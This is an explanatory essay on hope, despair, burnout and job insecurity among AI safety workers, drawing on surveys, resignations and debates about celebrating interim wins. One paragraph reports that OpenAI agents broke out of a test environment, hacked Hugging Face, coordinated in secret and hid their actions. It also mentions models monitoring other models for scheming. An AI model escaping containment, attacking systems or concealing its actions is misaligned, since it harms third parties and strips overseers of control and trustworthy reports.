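# Hope, despair and motivation in the AI safety community, and whether celebrating interim wins helps

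## What is the argument about hope in AI safety?

People who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how hopeful they should be and whether to celebrate partial successes. Suppose a small policy team has spent two years on a state bill like California's SB 53, and the governor signs it. SB 53, enacted in 2025, was the first American law to regulate catastrophic risks from AI directly, and New York followed. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. The team could throw a party and write to its supporters that its work is getting results, or it could mention the signing at Monday's meeting and move on.

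The *Celebrating wins discussion thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, opens with a list of wins from 2025 that includes SB 53. Most of the other entries include figures. For example, companies had kept 92% of the cage-free egg pledges that fell due by 2024, and a $96.3 million grant for mosquito nets should avert over 20,000 deaths. The entry for SB 53 lists only the law's provisions. Nobody can say how much risk the law removed, if any, and much of the argument about celebrating wins concerns that uncertainty.

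Research results raise the same difficulty. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from March, described what it called perhaps the best news so far on AI safety. Human supervision alone could arguably no longer keep models safe, but alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) was still improving. Models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. A lab team that celebrated this news in March would have had to reconsider it in July, when about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), investigators found that the agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that coordinated in secret, and that many tried to hide what they had done.

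The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy workers, campaigners, funders and volunteers who try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, along with people trying to enter the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes it as a small world of nonprofits in which two of the most quoted people are married to each other. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger put it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, but in December 2025 an alignment workshop in San Diego drew over 300 people, according to *AI in 2025*. Its members fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. They worry most about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with goals that its makers did not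 intend. Many outsiders dispute these premises.

### The terms

Many philosophers distinguish hope from optimism, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. On the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hoping for an outcome means wanting it and believing it possible, however unlikely. Optimism adds the belief that the outcome will probably happen, so a patient can hope for a cure she does not expect. By this standard, even the gloomiest wing of the AI safety community has hope. *The Problem*, a primer from that wing, holds that governments could still avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

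The standard account is incomplete, though, because someone can want an outcome, accept that it is possible, and still have given up on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who hopes must also engage emotionally with the outcome in some distinctive way. Philosophers still disagree about whether hope adds any motivation beyond the desire it includes. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas thought that it could. He held that people hope only for things that are hard to get but within reach, so hope involves recognizing the difficulty as well as the possibility and can move a person to put in the work.

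In this argument, despair is the belief that nothing one does can make a worthwhile difference. It concerns one's own actions, so it is not quite the opposite of hope. A researcher who thinks that the US and Chinese governments may still manage the risks from AI, but that her own work makes no difference, has both hope and despair.

People in the field often state how dangerous they think AI is as a p(doom), their probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Even one person's figures can vary. *The Problem* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited living AI scientists, calling 10% a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him from April 2024, when he put the existential threat at more than 50%. A person's timelines are their estimate of how soon AI will match or surpass humans at most work.

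A person can have a high p(doom) and still be hopeful, or a low one and despair. For example, an engineer might put hers at 90% but think that better monitoring of AI agents could lower it to 89%. Across eight billion people, that one percentage point is 80 million lives in expectation, so she works with determination and has hope without optimism. Her colleague puts his at 10%, so he expects a good outcome, but he thinks a few executives will decide it without him. He despairs of contributing and has stopped trying.

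A project can even be worth more by a pessimist's estimate than by an optimist's. Suppose it doubles the odds of survival, the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of doom. If the chance of survival starts at 10%, doubling the odds raises it to about 18%, a gain of 8 points. If it starts at 90%, it rises to about 95%, a gain of 5. Pessimism makes the gain small only when it is extreme. From a 1% chance of survival, the same project adds about one point.

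An interim win is a partial success, such as a law, a company commitment or a research result, that leaves the main danger unresolved. Complacency is a fall in effort or vigilance because people believe the danger has shrunk more than it has. Easing off is sensible when the danger really has shrunk, but it is hard to tell this apart from complacency because nobody can measure the danger directly.

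### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about hope usually mix up what is true about the danger, what state of mind helps a person work, and what message helps a movement. They can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others.

Judging how dangerous AI is takes evidence about AI systems and the institutions around them, not about whether worry hurts morale or raises money. Some of that evidence is poor. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then published richer data on its own work and found only a small increase on a similar metric. Readers deciding how worried to be have to weigh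 the two reports against each other.

Someone can accept the most pessimistic view of AI risk and still reject the attitude that is supposed to follow from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed "Death with Dignity" as the way to face near-certain doom. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish granted for the sake of argument that doom was very likely and that the goal was to raise the odds of survival, but he rejected the mindset because he found it demotivating. He preferred to think like a card player who knows that he loses from most positions and keeps watching for the draw that would save him. Ladish was describing what motivates him, and another reader could sincerely report the opposite. Which reaction is typical is a psychological question that facts about AI can't settle.

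Public messaging raises different problems, because the audience has its own concerns. In *Have we already lost?* (2026), AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan counts the American public's distrust of AI among his reasons for optimism, but says it comes from things like power use and lost jobs. Even if a campaigner is right about extinction, they might therefore win more votes by talking about electricity. It is doubtful that those votes would make AI safer, and one commenter under Chan's post expected that vague anti-AI populism would not help the cause. Sharing good news also carries a risk, since companies can use it for safety-washing, which means pointing to safety activity to make themselves or their work look safer than they are.

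The answers constrain one another to some extent. An honest campaigner cannot spread a message she thinks is false, and few people can stay cheerful for long by avoiding the facts. Those limits still leave many options. A team could honestly celebrate every small advance in private to keep its members going and, in the same week, tell legislators that most of the danger remains.

### Two rival predictions

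The dispute about celebration rests on a disagreement about how marking a win affects later effort. Supporters predict that it raises effort because it raises efficacy, the belief that one's own action (self-efficacy) or a group's action (collective efficacy) can bring about the result. The *Celebrating wins discussion thread* opens by claiming that stories of impact "inspire an openness to ambitious bets, and motivate altruism", and that people will not hear such stories by default because the problems get so little attention. The post bases this on experience and does not test it. Opponents predict that marking a win lowers later effort because people feel less need. For example, people who hear that a bill has passed may assume somebody is dealing with the problem and leave the next fundraising letter unread.

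Both mechanisms could operate in the same person at once. As a crude illustration, if effort is proportional to efficacy multiplied by felt need, a celebration that raises efficacy by 20% and lowers felt need by 10% increases effort by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If felt need falls by 25% instead, effort drops by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). Whether celebration helps therefore depends on the size of each effect, and the answer may well differ between audiences. Celebration plausibly does the most good among people who already think the danger is grave but doubt that they can affect it, and the most harm among people who feel capable but are only half worried.

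A good test would give several groups the same facts about the same win, randomly choose which groups celebrate it, and track hours worked, money given, and how many volunteers return and staff stay over the following months. Because every group has the same facts, a drop in effort among those who celebrated couldn't be explained by the win having really made people safer. Good spirits at the celebration wouldn't help decide between the two camps, since both expect them. Researchers would also need to ask participants about efficacy and felt need before and after. If effort rose but efficacy didn't, the celebration probably worked in some other way, such as through friendship or a day's rest. Vigilance would need to be measured separately from hours, for instance by checking whether a team that campaigned for SB 53 later looks at the incident reports the law requires.

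A narrower version of the test varies only the description of progress. People hear either what they have achieved so far (to-date framing) or what remains to be done (to-go framing). This version is much easier to run in a laboratory, but it leaves out most of what makes a real celebration.

Simply comparing teams that celebrate interim wins with teams that don't would be misleading, because successful, well-funded teams have more to celebrate and would keep their staff anyway. Direct evidence on AI safety workers is thin and comes mostly from surveys and personal accounts, so the stronger tests have to come from other groups. Applying those results to AI safety assumes that partial progress against a danger nobody can measure affects people in the same way as partial progress towards a goal they can see, and that assumption could easily be wrong.

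### The mood from 2022 to late 2026

Public statements and events roughly show how the mood in the AI safety community has changed over time. They come from a few prominent people and may poorly reflect how everyone else feels.

- In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on April Fool's Day, though *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took most of it as serious.
- In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers held the first Alignment Workshop, and interest in the field grew explosively from there.
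- By mid-2024, according to *Have we already lost?*, there was a plan for victory: buy time through companies' voluntary commitments, and spend it getting AI systems to help make later ones safe.
- In November 2024 Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and Chan decided, as he recalls in *Have we already lost?*, that AI governance was now in "hard mode".
- In 2025 California and New York passed their laws on catastrophic risk.
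- In April 2026 Chan asked whether the community had already lost, and answered no.
- In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the safety researcher Alex Turner announced his resignation from Google DeepMind.
- On September 9, 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and public attention surged as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, an episode that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe and that Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, treats as a turning point.
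- In November 2026 Mother Jones found that the most extreme fears, which used to concern perhaps a decade ahead, now concerned the next few years, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry".
- In the third week of that month Zvi, in *AI #195*, a widely read newsletter, warned that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year and also might not; a week later, at Thanksgiving, Zvi, in *AI #196*, gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

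## How common is distress among people who work on AI risk?

Clearer Thinking, a self-improvement organization, ran the most recent survey of how people less prominent than Kokotajlo and Coxon feel. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results in an interview recorded in June 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's biggest problems.

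Greenberg's team asked people in this kind of work whether they found it psychologically hard, how hard, in what ways, and what had helped. The number of respondents per question varied from about 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway through. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

The typical respondent was strained but functioning. Very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder, but the median respondent picked six problems from a list of psychological challenges. The intervals in the table assume 80 respondents, the approximate total given in the written summary of the interview, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*.

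| Response | Share | 95% interval with 80 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
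| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% |
| Work suffers at least moderately from these problems | 52% | 41–63% |
| Has considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% |

Greenberg noted that the most common problems are not necessarily the most severe. The 59% figure for burnout includes anyone with "some experience" of it, and he said people use the word for anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function. Some may have recovered years ago, but others were clearly struggling. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating", and another wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough".

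The 29% for hopelessness or depression is the most important row for the argument about hope, but it is hard to interpret because it merges two conditions. People can be depressed for reasons unrelated to AI, and they can decide that their work is useless yet stay cheerful. Among respondents who meant hopelessness, some were probably thinking about the fate of the world and others about their own usefulness, and only the second group has the kind of despair that matters for motivation. That kind of despair could therefore be much rarer than 29%, or more common if people who had given up didn't think of that as a psychological problem and left the box blank.

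### How much weight the percentages can bear

If the 80 respondents were a random sample of everyone who works on these problems, the standard error of a percentage would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For hopelessness or depression, this is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 80), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 19% to 39%. It would be 18% to 40% with 60 respondents and 21% to 37% with 110. Imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety all lie within six points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of which is more common.

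But the respondents were self-selected. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum to an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. Someone just back from three months of burnout had a more obvious reason to respond than a contented colleague did.

The result depends heavily on who chose to respond. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to take the survey as people who hadn't, a true rate of 42% would have produced the reported 59%. The bias could also run the other way, since exhausted people may skip surveys. The survey was open to people who had left this kind of work, but many of them have presumably stopped reading the forum. If burnout halved the chance of responding, the true rate would be about 74%. Both 42% and 74% fall outside the sampling interval in the table. Recruiting a thousand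 people in the same way would narrow that interval but wouldn't fix the bias.

The published percentages also don't separate people who work on AI risk from people who work on other causes. The invitation listed existential risk and AI safety alongside climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. An animal welfare campaigner who watches slaughterhouse footage has different reasons for guilt and sleeplessness than a researcher has who thinks everyone might die in 2030.

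About 23 of the 80 respondents (29%) reported hopelessness or depression, but we can't tell from this pooled rate whether these feelings were more common among those who worked on AI. Suppose that half of the respondents did. If 15 of the 23 were in that half, the rate there would be 38%, against 20% for everyone else. If only 8 were, the two rates would be reversed.

People who discuss the results online often treat them as figures for AI safety alone, probably because much of the interview is about AI and human extinction, and the heading of the chapter that introduces the survey describes the respondents as people working on existential risk. Greenberg mentioned animal welfare when he described the sample, but people tend to leave this out when they copy the percentages into a post. A fair summary is that most respondents reported some psychological strain, but they worked on several grave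 problems and had chosen to answer questions about such strain.

### Older and smaller surveys of the field itself

In a small study, a community organizer in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people in AI safety for about an hour each and found that many of the conversations had a sad undertone. The organizer then turned common difficulties from the interviews into a questionnaire, which 37 people answered. Seventeen worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

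Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 14 (39%) had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and another 12 had sometimes felt that way. About 83% had at least sometimes experienced low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% figure would run from about 23% to 55%. Most people who have looked for a job have sometimes doubted themselves, so the 83% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The organizer also warned that they were not a trained social scientist or statistician and that the results would contain errors.

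The questions were about the difficulty of building a career and didn't mention catastrophe. When respondents rated what held them back on a scale from 0 to 5, a lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors at 3.03. More than half were still trying to enter the field, in a region with few employers. Their loneliness is evidence about the AI safety community, but it may have little to do with how likely they think catastrophe is.

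In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop studied outlook and temperament in a larger group of about 125 alignment researchers. They work at AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, and recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The survey offered a $40 donation to AI safety organizations for each eligible respondent and covered personality, moral values and views on research, so people in distress had less reason to respond to it than to Clearer Thinking's survey. The survey is also dated. AE Studio built its tool for exploring the data on GPT-4, and most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within five years.

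Most of these researchers did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and over 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But respondents were noticeably more optimistic than they predicted the community would be about the field making significant progress before artificial general intelligence arrived. They also wrongly guessed that most of their peers expected artificial general intelligence within five years.

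This misreading matters for anyone deciding how openly to discuss good news. A researcher who thinks there is a decent chance of progress, but believes everyone around her is gloomier, may keep her hopes to herself to avoid looking naive. If many people do this, the group will sound more pessimistic than its members are. The survey can't show that this happened, because Berg and colleagues asked what people thought and what they expected others to think, but not what anyone said aloud.

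The alignment researchers also scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, a trait that covers proneness to stress and negative emotion. This was the largest gap among the traits on which they stood out. Some of the distress in the field may therefore come from traits people had before they joined it. Someone prone to worry is more likely to take a warning about extinction seriously, and would probably worry in another job too. However, differences in age and sex could account for part of the gap or hide some of it, because AE Studio's sample was mostly under 30 and about 90% male, while the general population scores came from the paper that validated the personality scales.

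About 18% of the sample led or helped to lead an alignment organization, and this group included a cluster of extremely optimistic people. The questions were about optimism in general, such as whether respondents saw the glass as half full. Berg and colleagues suggest that such optimism helps people lead, but it is just as possible that optimists are more likely to start organizations, or that running a surviving organization makes people more optimistic. Whatever the reason, a director who judges her staff's mood by her own could easily be wrong.

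### Sick leave and resignations

On September 22, 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had gone on sick leave with stress and were receiving counseling. *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a retelling by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News, attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing models before their release and alarm at how quickly AI was spreading and improving. Insiders described low morale and burnout. A former AISI researcher said that people who worked on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons were especially shaken, because models could now find flaws in code that humans had missed and generate viruses that don't occur in nature. The researcher said staff kept asking whether anything could stop what was happening.

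Another former employee blamed the workplace culture, arguing that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to very stressful and sometimes toxic management, according to *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, an account of the same report in the Russian daily Kommersant.

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar complaints. According to SBS News, one DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task. They said many colleagues were confused and quitting or taking leave for their mental health, partly because they felt they were losing control and partly because they felt they were building something harmful. The employee also mentioned an April dispute over the Pentagon's use of Google's AI for classified military work. So in this one interview, "harm" covered both AI escaping human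 control and its owners using it in ways staff object to.

Sick leave is in some ways better evidence of distress than a survey answer, because it means that somebody was too unwell to work. But the reported sick leave at AISI can't show how common distress is. The account in 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, a story in a South Korean trade daily, comes from four people, who spoke of "several" employees without saying how many people work there or how many were off sick the year before. Most employers with a few hundred staff probably have somebody away with stress in any given month. The story makes it very likely that some AISI staff were suffering and that some of them blamed the pace of AI, but we can't tell from it whether they were worse off than civil servants in another overworked office.

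The Financial Times also counted more than a dozen senior researchers who, over two years, had left the three companies after voicing concerns about safety. Such resignations don't reliably indicate distress, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of it. A person can resign on principle without being distressed, and distressed employees may stay because they need the salary or think they can do more good from the inside.

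A few departures did involve distress. In February 2026 Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He later quit and went home to Vietnam. SBS News reports that he said the damage to mental health from building something extremely intelligent was real and frightening. Pham's warning was about building AI, which suggests that the strain isn't limited to people who work on AI safety.

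In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon tells the BBC that people still at Anthropic are frightened too. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knew many of the people involved. But he had probably heard more from colleagues who shared his fears than from those who thought he was overreacting, and he was trying to persuade the public that development should slow down. His account is good evidence that some staff are frightened, but weak evidence of how common that fear is among them.

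### Extinction and jobs in the public's worries

Outside the field, "AI anxiety" usually means several things at once. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026), an associate professor at the University of Melbourne, describes a patient who used almost exactly those words. He didn't think the patient had clinical anxiety, just a persistent unease that he believes many people share. The anxiety he describes ranges from fears about jobs to existential dread. Such a broad description helps a worried reader feel less alone, but it is useless for estimating how many people fear extinction.

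Much of the worry that reporters describe is about work. Raconteur's *Living under the threat of an AI-related job carnage* relays a claim that constant fear of losing a job to AI could be causing anxiety, insomnia, paranoia and a loss of identity, even in otherwise healthy people. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was shaken to realize that AI systems would outdo him at writing code, which he had thought of as part of his identity (Fortune, 2026). Amodei has also warned about far worse dangers from AI, but here he was describing the loss of a skill.

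Fear of losing work to AI and fear of extinction rest on different beliefs about the future. An illustrator who expects AI to take her clients still expects there to be an economy in ten years, whereas someone who expects extinction may not bother to save for retirement. If a government banned the development of superintelligence, people who fear extinction would be hugely relieved, but the illustrator would still lose work to existing image generators. SB 53 should also do little to reassure her, because it covers catastrophic risks. Campaigners who see that the public is anxious about AI could therefore be wrong to assume that news of safety laws will reassure people or make them complacent.

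Separating the two fears in a survey would not be hard. Researchers could ask how often in the past two weeks a person had lost sleep over AI killing or disempowering humanity, and then ask the same question about AI taking their job. They should ask about sleep or concentration rather than whether AI might destroy the world, because many people hold alarming opinions without feeling alarmed. An AI safety researcher might report losing sleep over both, since she may think that the systems she is trying to make safe will be able to do her own job by next year.

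### What these surveys did not measure

None of these surveys followed the same people over time. Greenberg's team had its results by mid-June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack in July and the wave of public alarm in September. Comparing those results with the sick leave at AISI doesn't show that distress has risen, because the survey figures are checkbox answers covering several causes, while the sick leave was described in a newspaper's account of one institute.

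Before the 80,000 Hours interview, its host, Luisa Rodriguez, spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. She said they see newcomers start with something like a high, because they have learned something important and can help. A constant low-level sense of emergency may follow, and burnout becomes more common over the years. Therapists see people who seek therapy, so this pattern may not be typical. If it is, a fast-growing field will look healthier in a survey than it is, because so many of its members are in their first year.

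Older surveys covered a wider community and used different questions. *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, which surveyed 303 effective altruists, cautioned against taking its estimates at face value and called for replication. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programs for effective altruists, surveyed the community in 2023 and later launched another survey to help plan its programs for 2026. Repeating the same questions could reveal a trend, but only among effective altruists, many of whom don't work on AI risk.

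There is also no comparison group. The nearest thing to one is the 2022 EA Survey. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents said involvement in effective altruism had been neutral or good for their mental health, though people the movement had hurt were more likely to have left before the survey reached them. The survey result doesn't contradict Greenberg's, because someone can struggle to switch off in the evening, feel guilty about weekends, and still be happier than she was in a job that seemed pointless. But it does suggest that listing only the problems gives a lopsided picture of how the work affects people.

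A proper comparison would give the same questionnaire to AI safety workers and to people of similar age and education in other demanding jobs, such as early-career academics, who report some of the same problems at similar rates. Splitting Clearer Thinking's respondents by cause would be an easier start, but the sample is too small to reveal much. With 40 people in AI and 40 in everything else, the margin of error on the difference between their rates of hopelessness or depression would be about 20 percentage points either way, so only a very large gap could be distinguished from chance.

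The surveys also don't show whether a high p(doom) makes people miserable. That link is central to the argument about hope, since many people assume that bleak estimates cause despair and that softening them would help. Researchers could test the link by adding two questions, one about p(doom) and one about timelines. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between p(doom) and distress, they would need about 85 respondents, and for a correlation of 0.2, nearly 200.

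Even a clear correlation would leave the cause uncertain. Berg and colleagues found that personality and moral values together predicted researchers' views about alignment better than chance, so an anxious temperament might produce both a high p(doom) and distress. A better study would survey the same people every few months and check whether their distress rose after their p(doom) did. It would also need to record what they were doing about the risk, because Rodriguez reports that some of Greenberg's respondents became less anxious once they started concrete work. Nothing suggests that they had become more optimistic about AI.

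## Does the distress come from the danger or from the job?

If people become less anxious once they start concrete work, they may have been anxious because they felt helpless about AI or because they didn't have a job. Some people in the field mainly blame the belief that AI may soon kill everyone, while others point to short contracts and fierce competition, which also make people miserable in many professions unrelated to extinction risk.

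### How the belief could do the damage

*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a 2023 post by a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, illustrates six common patterns, each with a short sketch of a person. When a reader asked whether the problems were specific to AI safety, the therapist replied that they weren't unique to it but came up far more often with these clients than with others.

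The belief could hurt people partly because the threat never ends. Unlike a firefighter, who eventually goes home, a person who fears superintelligence never hears that the danger has passed. In one sketch, Bella doesn't know whether she has one year left or five, and her own therapist makes her more anxious by treating the fear as irrational. Public warnings have also become more urgent. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill huge numbers of people or somebody could overthrow the government. The magazine called such an early date an outlier even within the AI safety community. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) reports that a friend likened this kind of talk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops.

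Someone who thinks the forecast could change any week has a reason to keep checking the news. Chang, a scientist in another of the sketches, constantly checks AI safety influencers on Twitter, reads LessWrong and watches AI podcasts. But checking rarely settles much. The conflicting METR and OpenAI reports of November 2026, for example, didn't change what a worried reader should do the next morning unless she was choosing an employer or a research project.

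Work with such high stakes also has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a researcher believes that each hour of her work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, she saves one life in expectation for every 125 hours she works, so a three-week vacation seems to mean one fewer life saved. That calculation is wrong if the vacation lets her keep working for another ten years, but she may still feel guilty about taking it. Dmitry, a student in the therapist's post, neglects everything except AI safety until he burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can't work on AI safety.

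That guilt may have more to do with ethics than with AI. *EA is bad for mental health*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links shame and never feeling good enough to the ideal of doing as much good as possible, though it says this could be a minor cause. Someone who raises money for mosquito nets could make a similar calculation about every restaurant meal, counting the nets the money would have bought.

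The belief can also make ordinary plans seem pointless. Alex, an engineer at an anti-aging startup, quits because he expects AI either to destroy humanity or to stop aging anyway. He wonders whether he should invest, exercise or even floss. These plans seem worthless to him because he is sure that AI will soon transform everything, for better or worse. Fear of extinction alone wouldn't justify that view, because a 10% chance of dying from AI before retirement takes only about a tenth off the expected value of a pension. An optimist who expects superintelligence by 2030 could therefore find ordinary plans more pointless than a pessimist who expects it in 2070.

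Some people in the field claim that burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope and rarely from overwork. They point to people who take weeks or months off and come back with the same problem. That is decent evidence against overwork in those cases, but it doesn't show that lack of hope is the cause, because a bad manager or an expiring grant would also still be there after a break.

Depression can cause hopelessness, too. If a researcher feels hopeless about her friendships and her health as well as about AI, it is probably a symptom of depression. And if she has thought for years that AI safety would probably fail but felt fine until last spring, that belief is unlikely to be what made her ill.

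Some evidence suggests that believing in the danger can harm people who don't work in the field. One parent who commented on the therapist's post had learned how serious the threat might be only after having a second child. The parent saw no way to help and couldn't stop feeling responsible for the children's future suffering. Lacking a permanent job doesn't explain this distress, but one comment can't show how many parents feel the same.

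### The comparison with academia

Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who doesn't work in AI safety, questions whether the work is unusually harmful to the people who do it. In a 2026 discussion of the Clearer Thinking survey, Bene granted that the story about people struggling under the threat of extinction was partly true, "but it's also flattering". People have a motive to believe that they suffer because their work is important. Long hours, perfectionism and competition for status are a duller explanation. Bene then compared the survey with studies of early-career academics.

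| Problem | Clearer Thinking's respondents | Academics | Source of the academic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns | *Nature*'s 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | Study of 302 Australian PhD students |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | Study of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the COVID-19 pandemic |
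| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | Meta-analysis of studies of PhD students |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | *Nature*'s survey of 7,600 postdocs |

Bene had GPT, OpenAI's language model, find the academic figures, so they are only a starting point for comparison. The questions don't match, since ranking work-life balance among one's top five concerns is different from being unable to switch off. The researchers in Berlin were also surveyed during a pandemic, an obvious reason for loneliness. For anxiety, Bene lists two academic figures, 39.3% and 17%, so the choice of study can more than double the academic rate.

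The academics may have higher rates of depression than the respondents to Clearer Thinking's survey, since the survey's 29% figure also includes hopelessness and very few respondents seemed clinically depressed.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that people must fear extinction to feel this bad. But two groups can be equally distressed for different reasons. Another commenter objected that academics suffer from bad pay, a glut of PhDs and a lack of job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are as distressed without those problems, something else must be hurting them, and the danger is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument if AI safety jobs really are secure.

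### How secure the work is

Nobody seems to know what share of people pursuing AI safety careers have stable jobs. 80,000 Hours has been collecting something like a census since 2024, but Bene couldn't find any published totals by employment status, so Bene pieced together figures from several other sources and concluded that the field has a substantial gig economy.

A 2025 estimate put the staff of self-described AI safety organizations at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, probably an undercount. People who run training programs projected 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026 on research fellowships, which are temporary programs for people entering the field, and about 300 places on other fellowships. Many last between nine weeks and five months, and some are part-time. If the average place amounted to three months of full-time work, the fellows would together do 575 to 700 years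 of work, more than half of what the 1,100 staff do in a year.

Getting one of these places is hard. MATS, a large research fellowship, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4–7%. Its co-director says that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers without better options. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of ten such programs would have a 60% chance of being rejected by all ten. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a strong applicant tends to impress several programs, so the share of applicants rejected by all ten would be higher. Ezra, another of the therapist's sketches, applies to several organizations without success and takes a job outside AI safety because he has to pay his bills.

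Fellows who do get in soon have to apply again. About 75% of MATS fellows now go on to an extension of six to twelve months, which in 2024 required an outside grant. MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extension:

- six were doing independent research
- four were in PhD programs
- three worked at established organizations
- three were unemployed.

MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being too few positions for the number of interested researchers. With only 18 people, the 95% interval for the unemployment rate runs from about 6% to 39%, so 17% is too imprecise to quote as the rate for the field. But hiring managers and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 also described organizations that would hire only senior people who needed almost no supervision, which makes it harder for someone leaving a first fellowship to find a job.

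Other figures are less bleak. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety, and only 11% of 647 alumni of nine fellowships went on to another fellowship. Bene suspects that the people who stay are mostly moving between temporary positions, but they could also have found steady jobs. There is no way to tell without data on their contracts.

Bene concedes that some fellowships pay well but says they resemble academic jobs more closely in their insecurity. A postdoc's funding usually lasts a year or more, while a fellow may be looking for the next position within weeks of starting. Even a well-funded field can become less secure for the people entering it if funders pay for new training places faster than organizations create permanent jobs.

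Short-term positions are probably hardest on people in mid-career, who, as Bene points out, have less patience and slack in their lives. A lawyer with two children and a mortgage may stay in her current job rather than join a ten-week program, while a 24-year-old can sleep on a friend's couch between fellowships.

Expiring grants are unlikely to explain the low morale at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, where staff have regular salaries. Overwork or bad management could explain it, but so could the alarm that some of the staff described.

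### People outside the main centers

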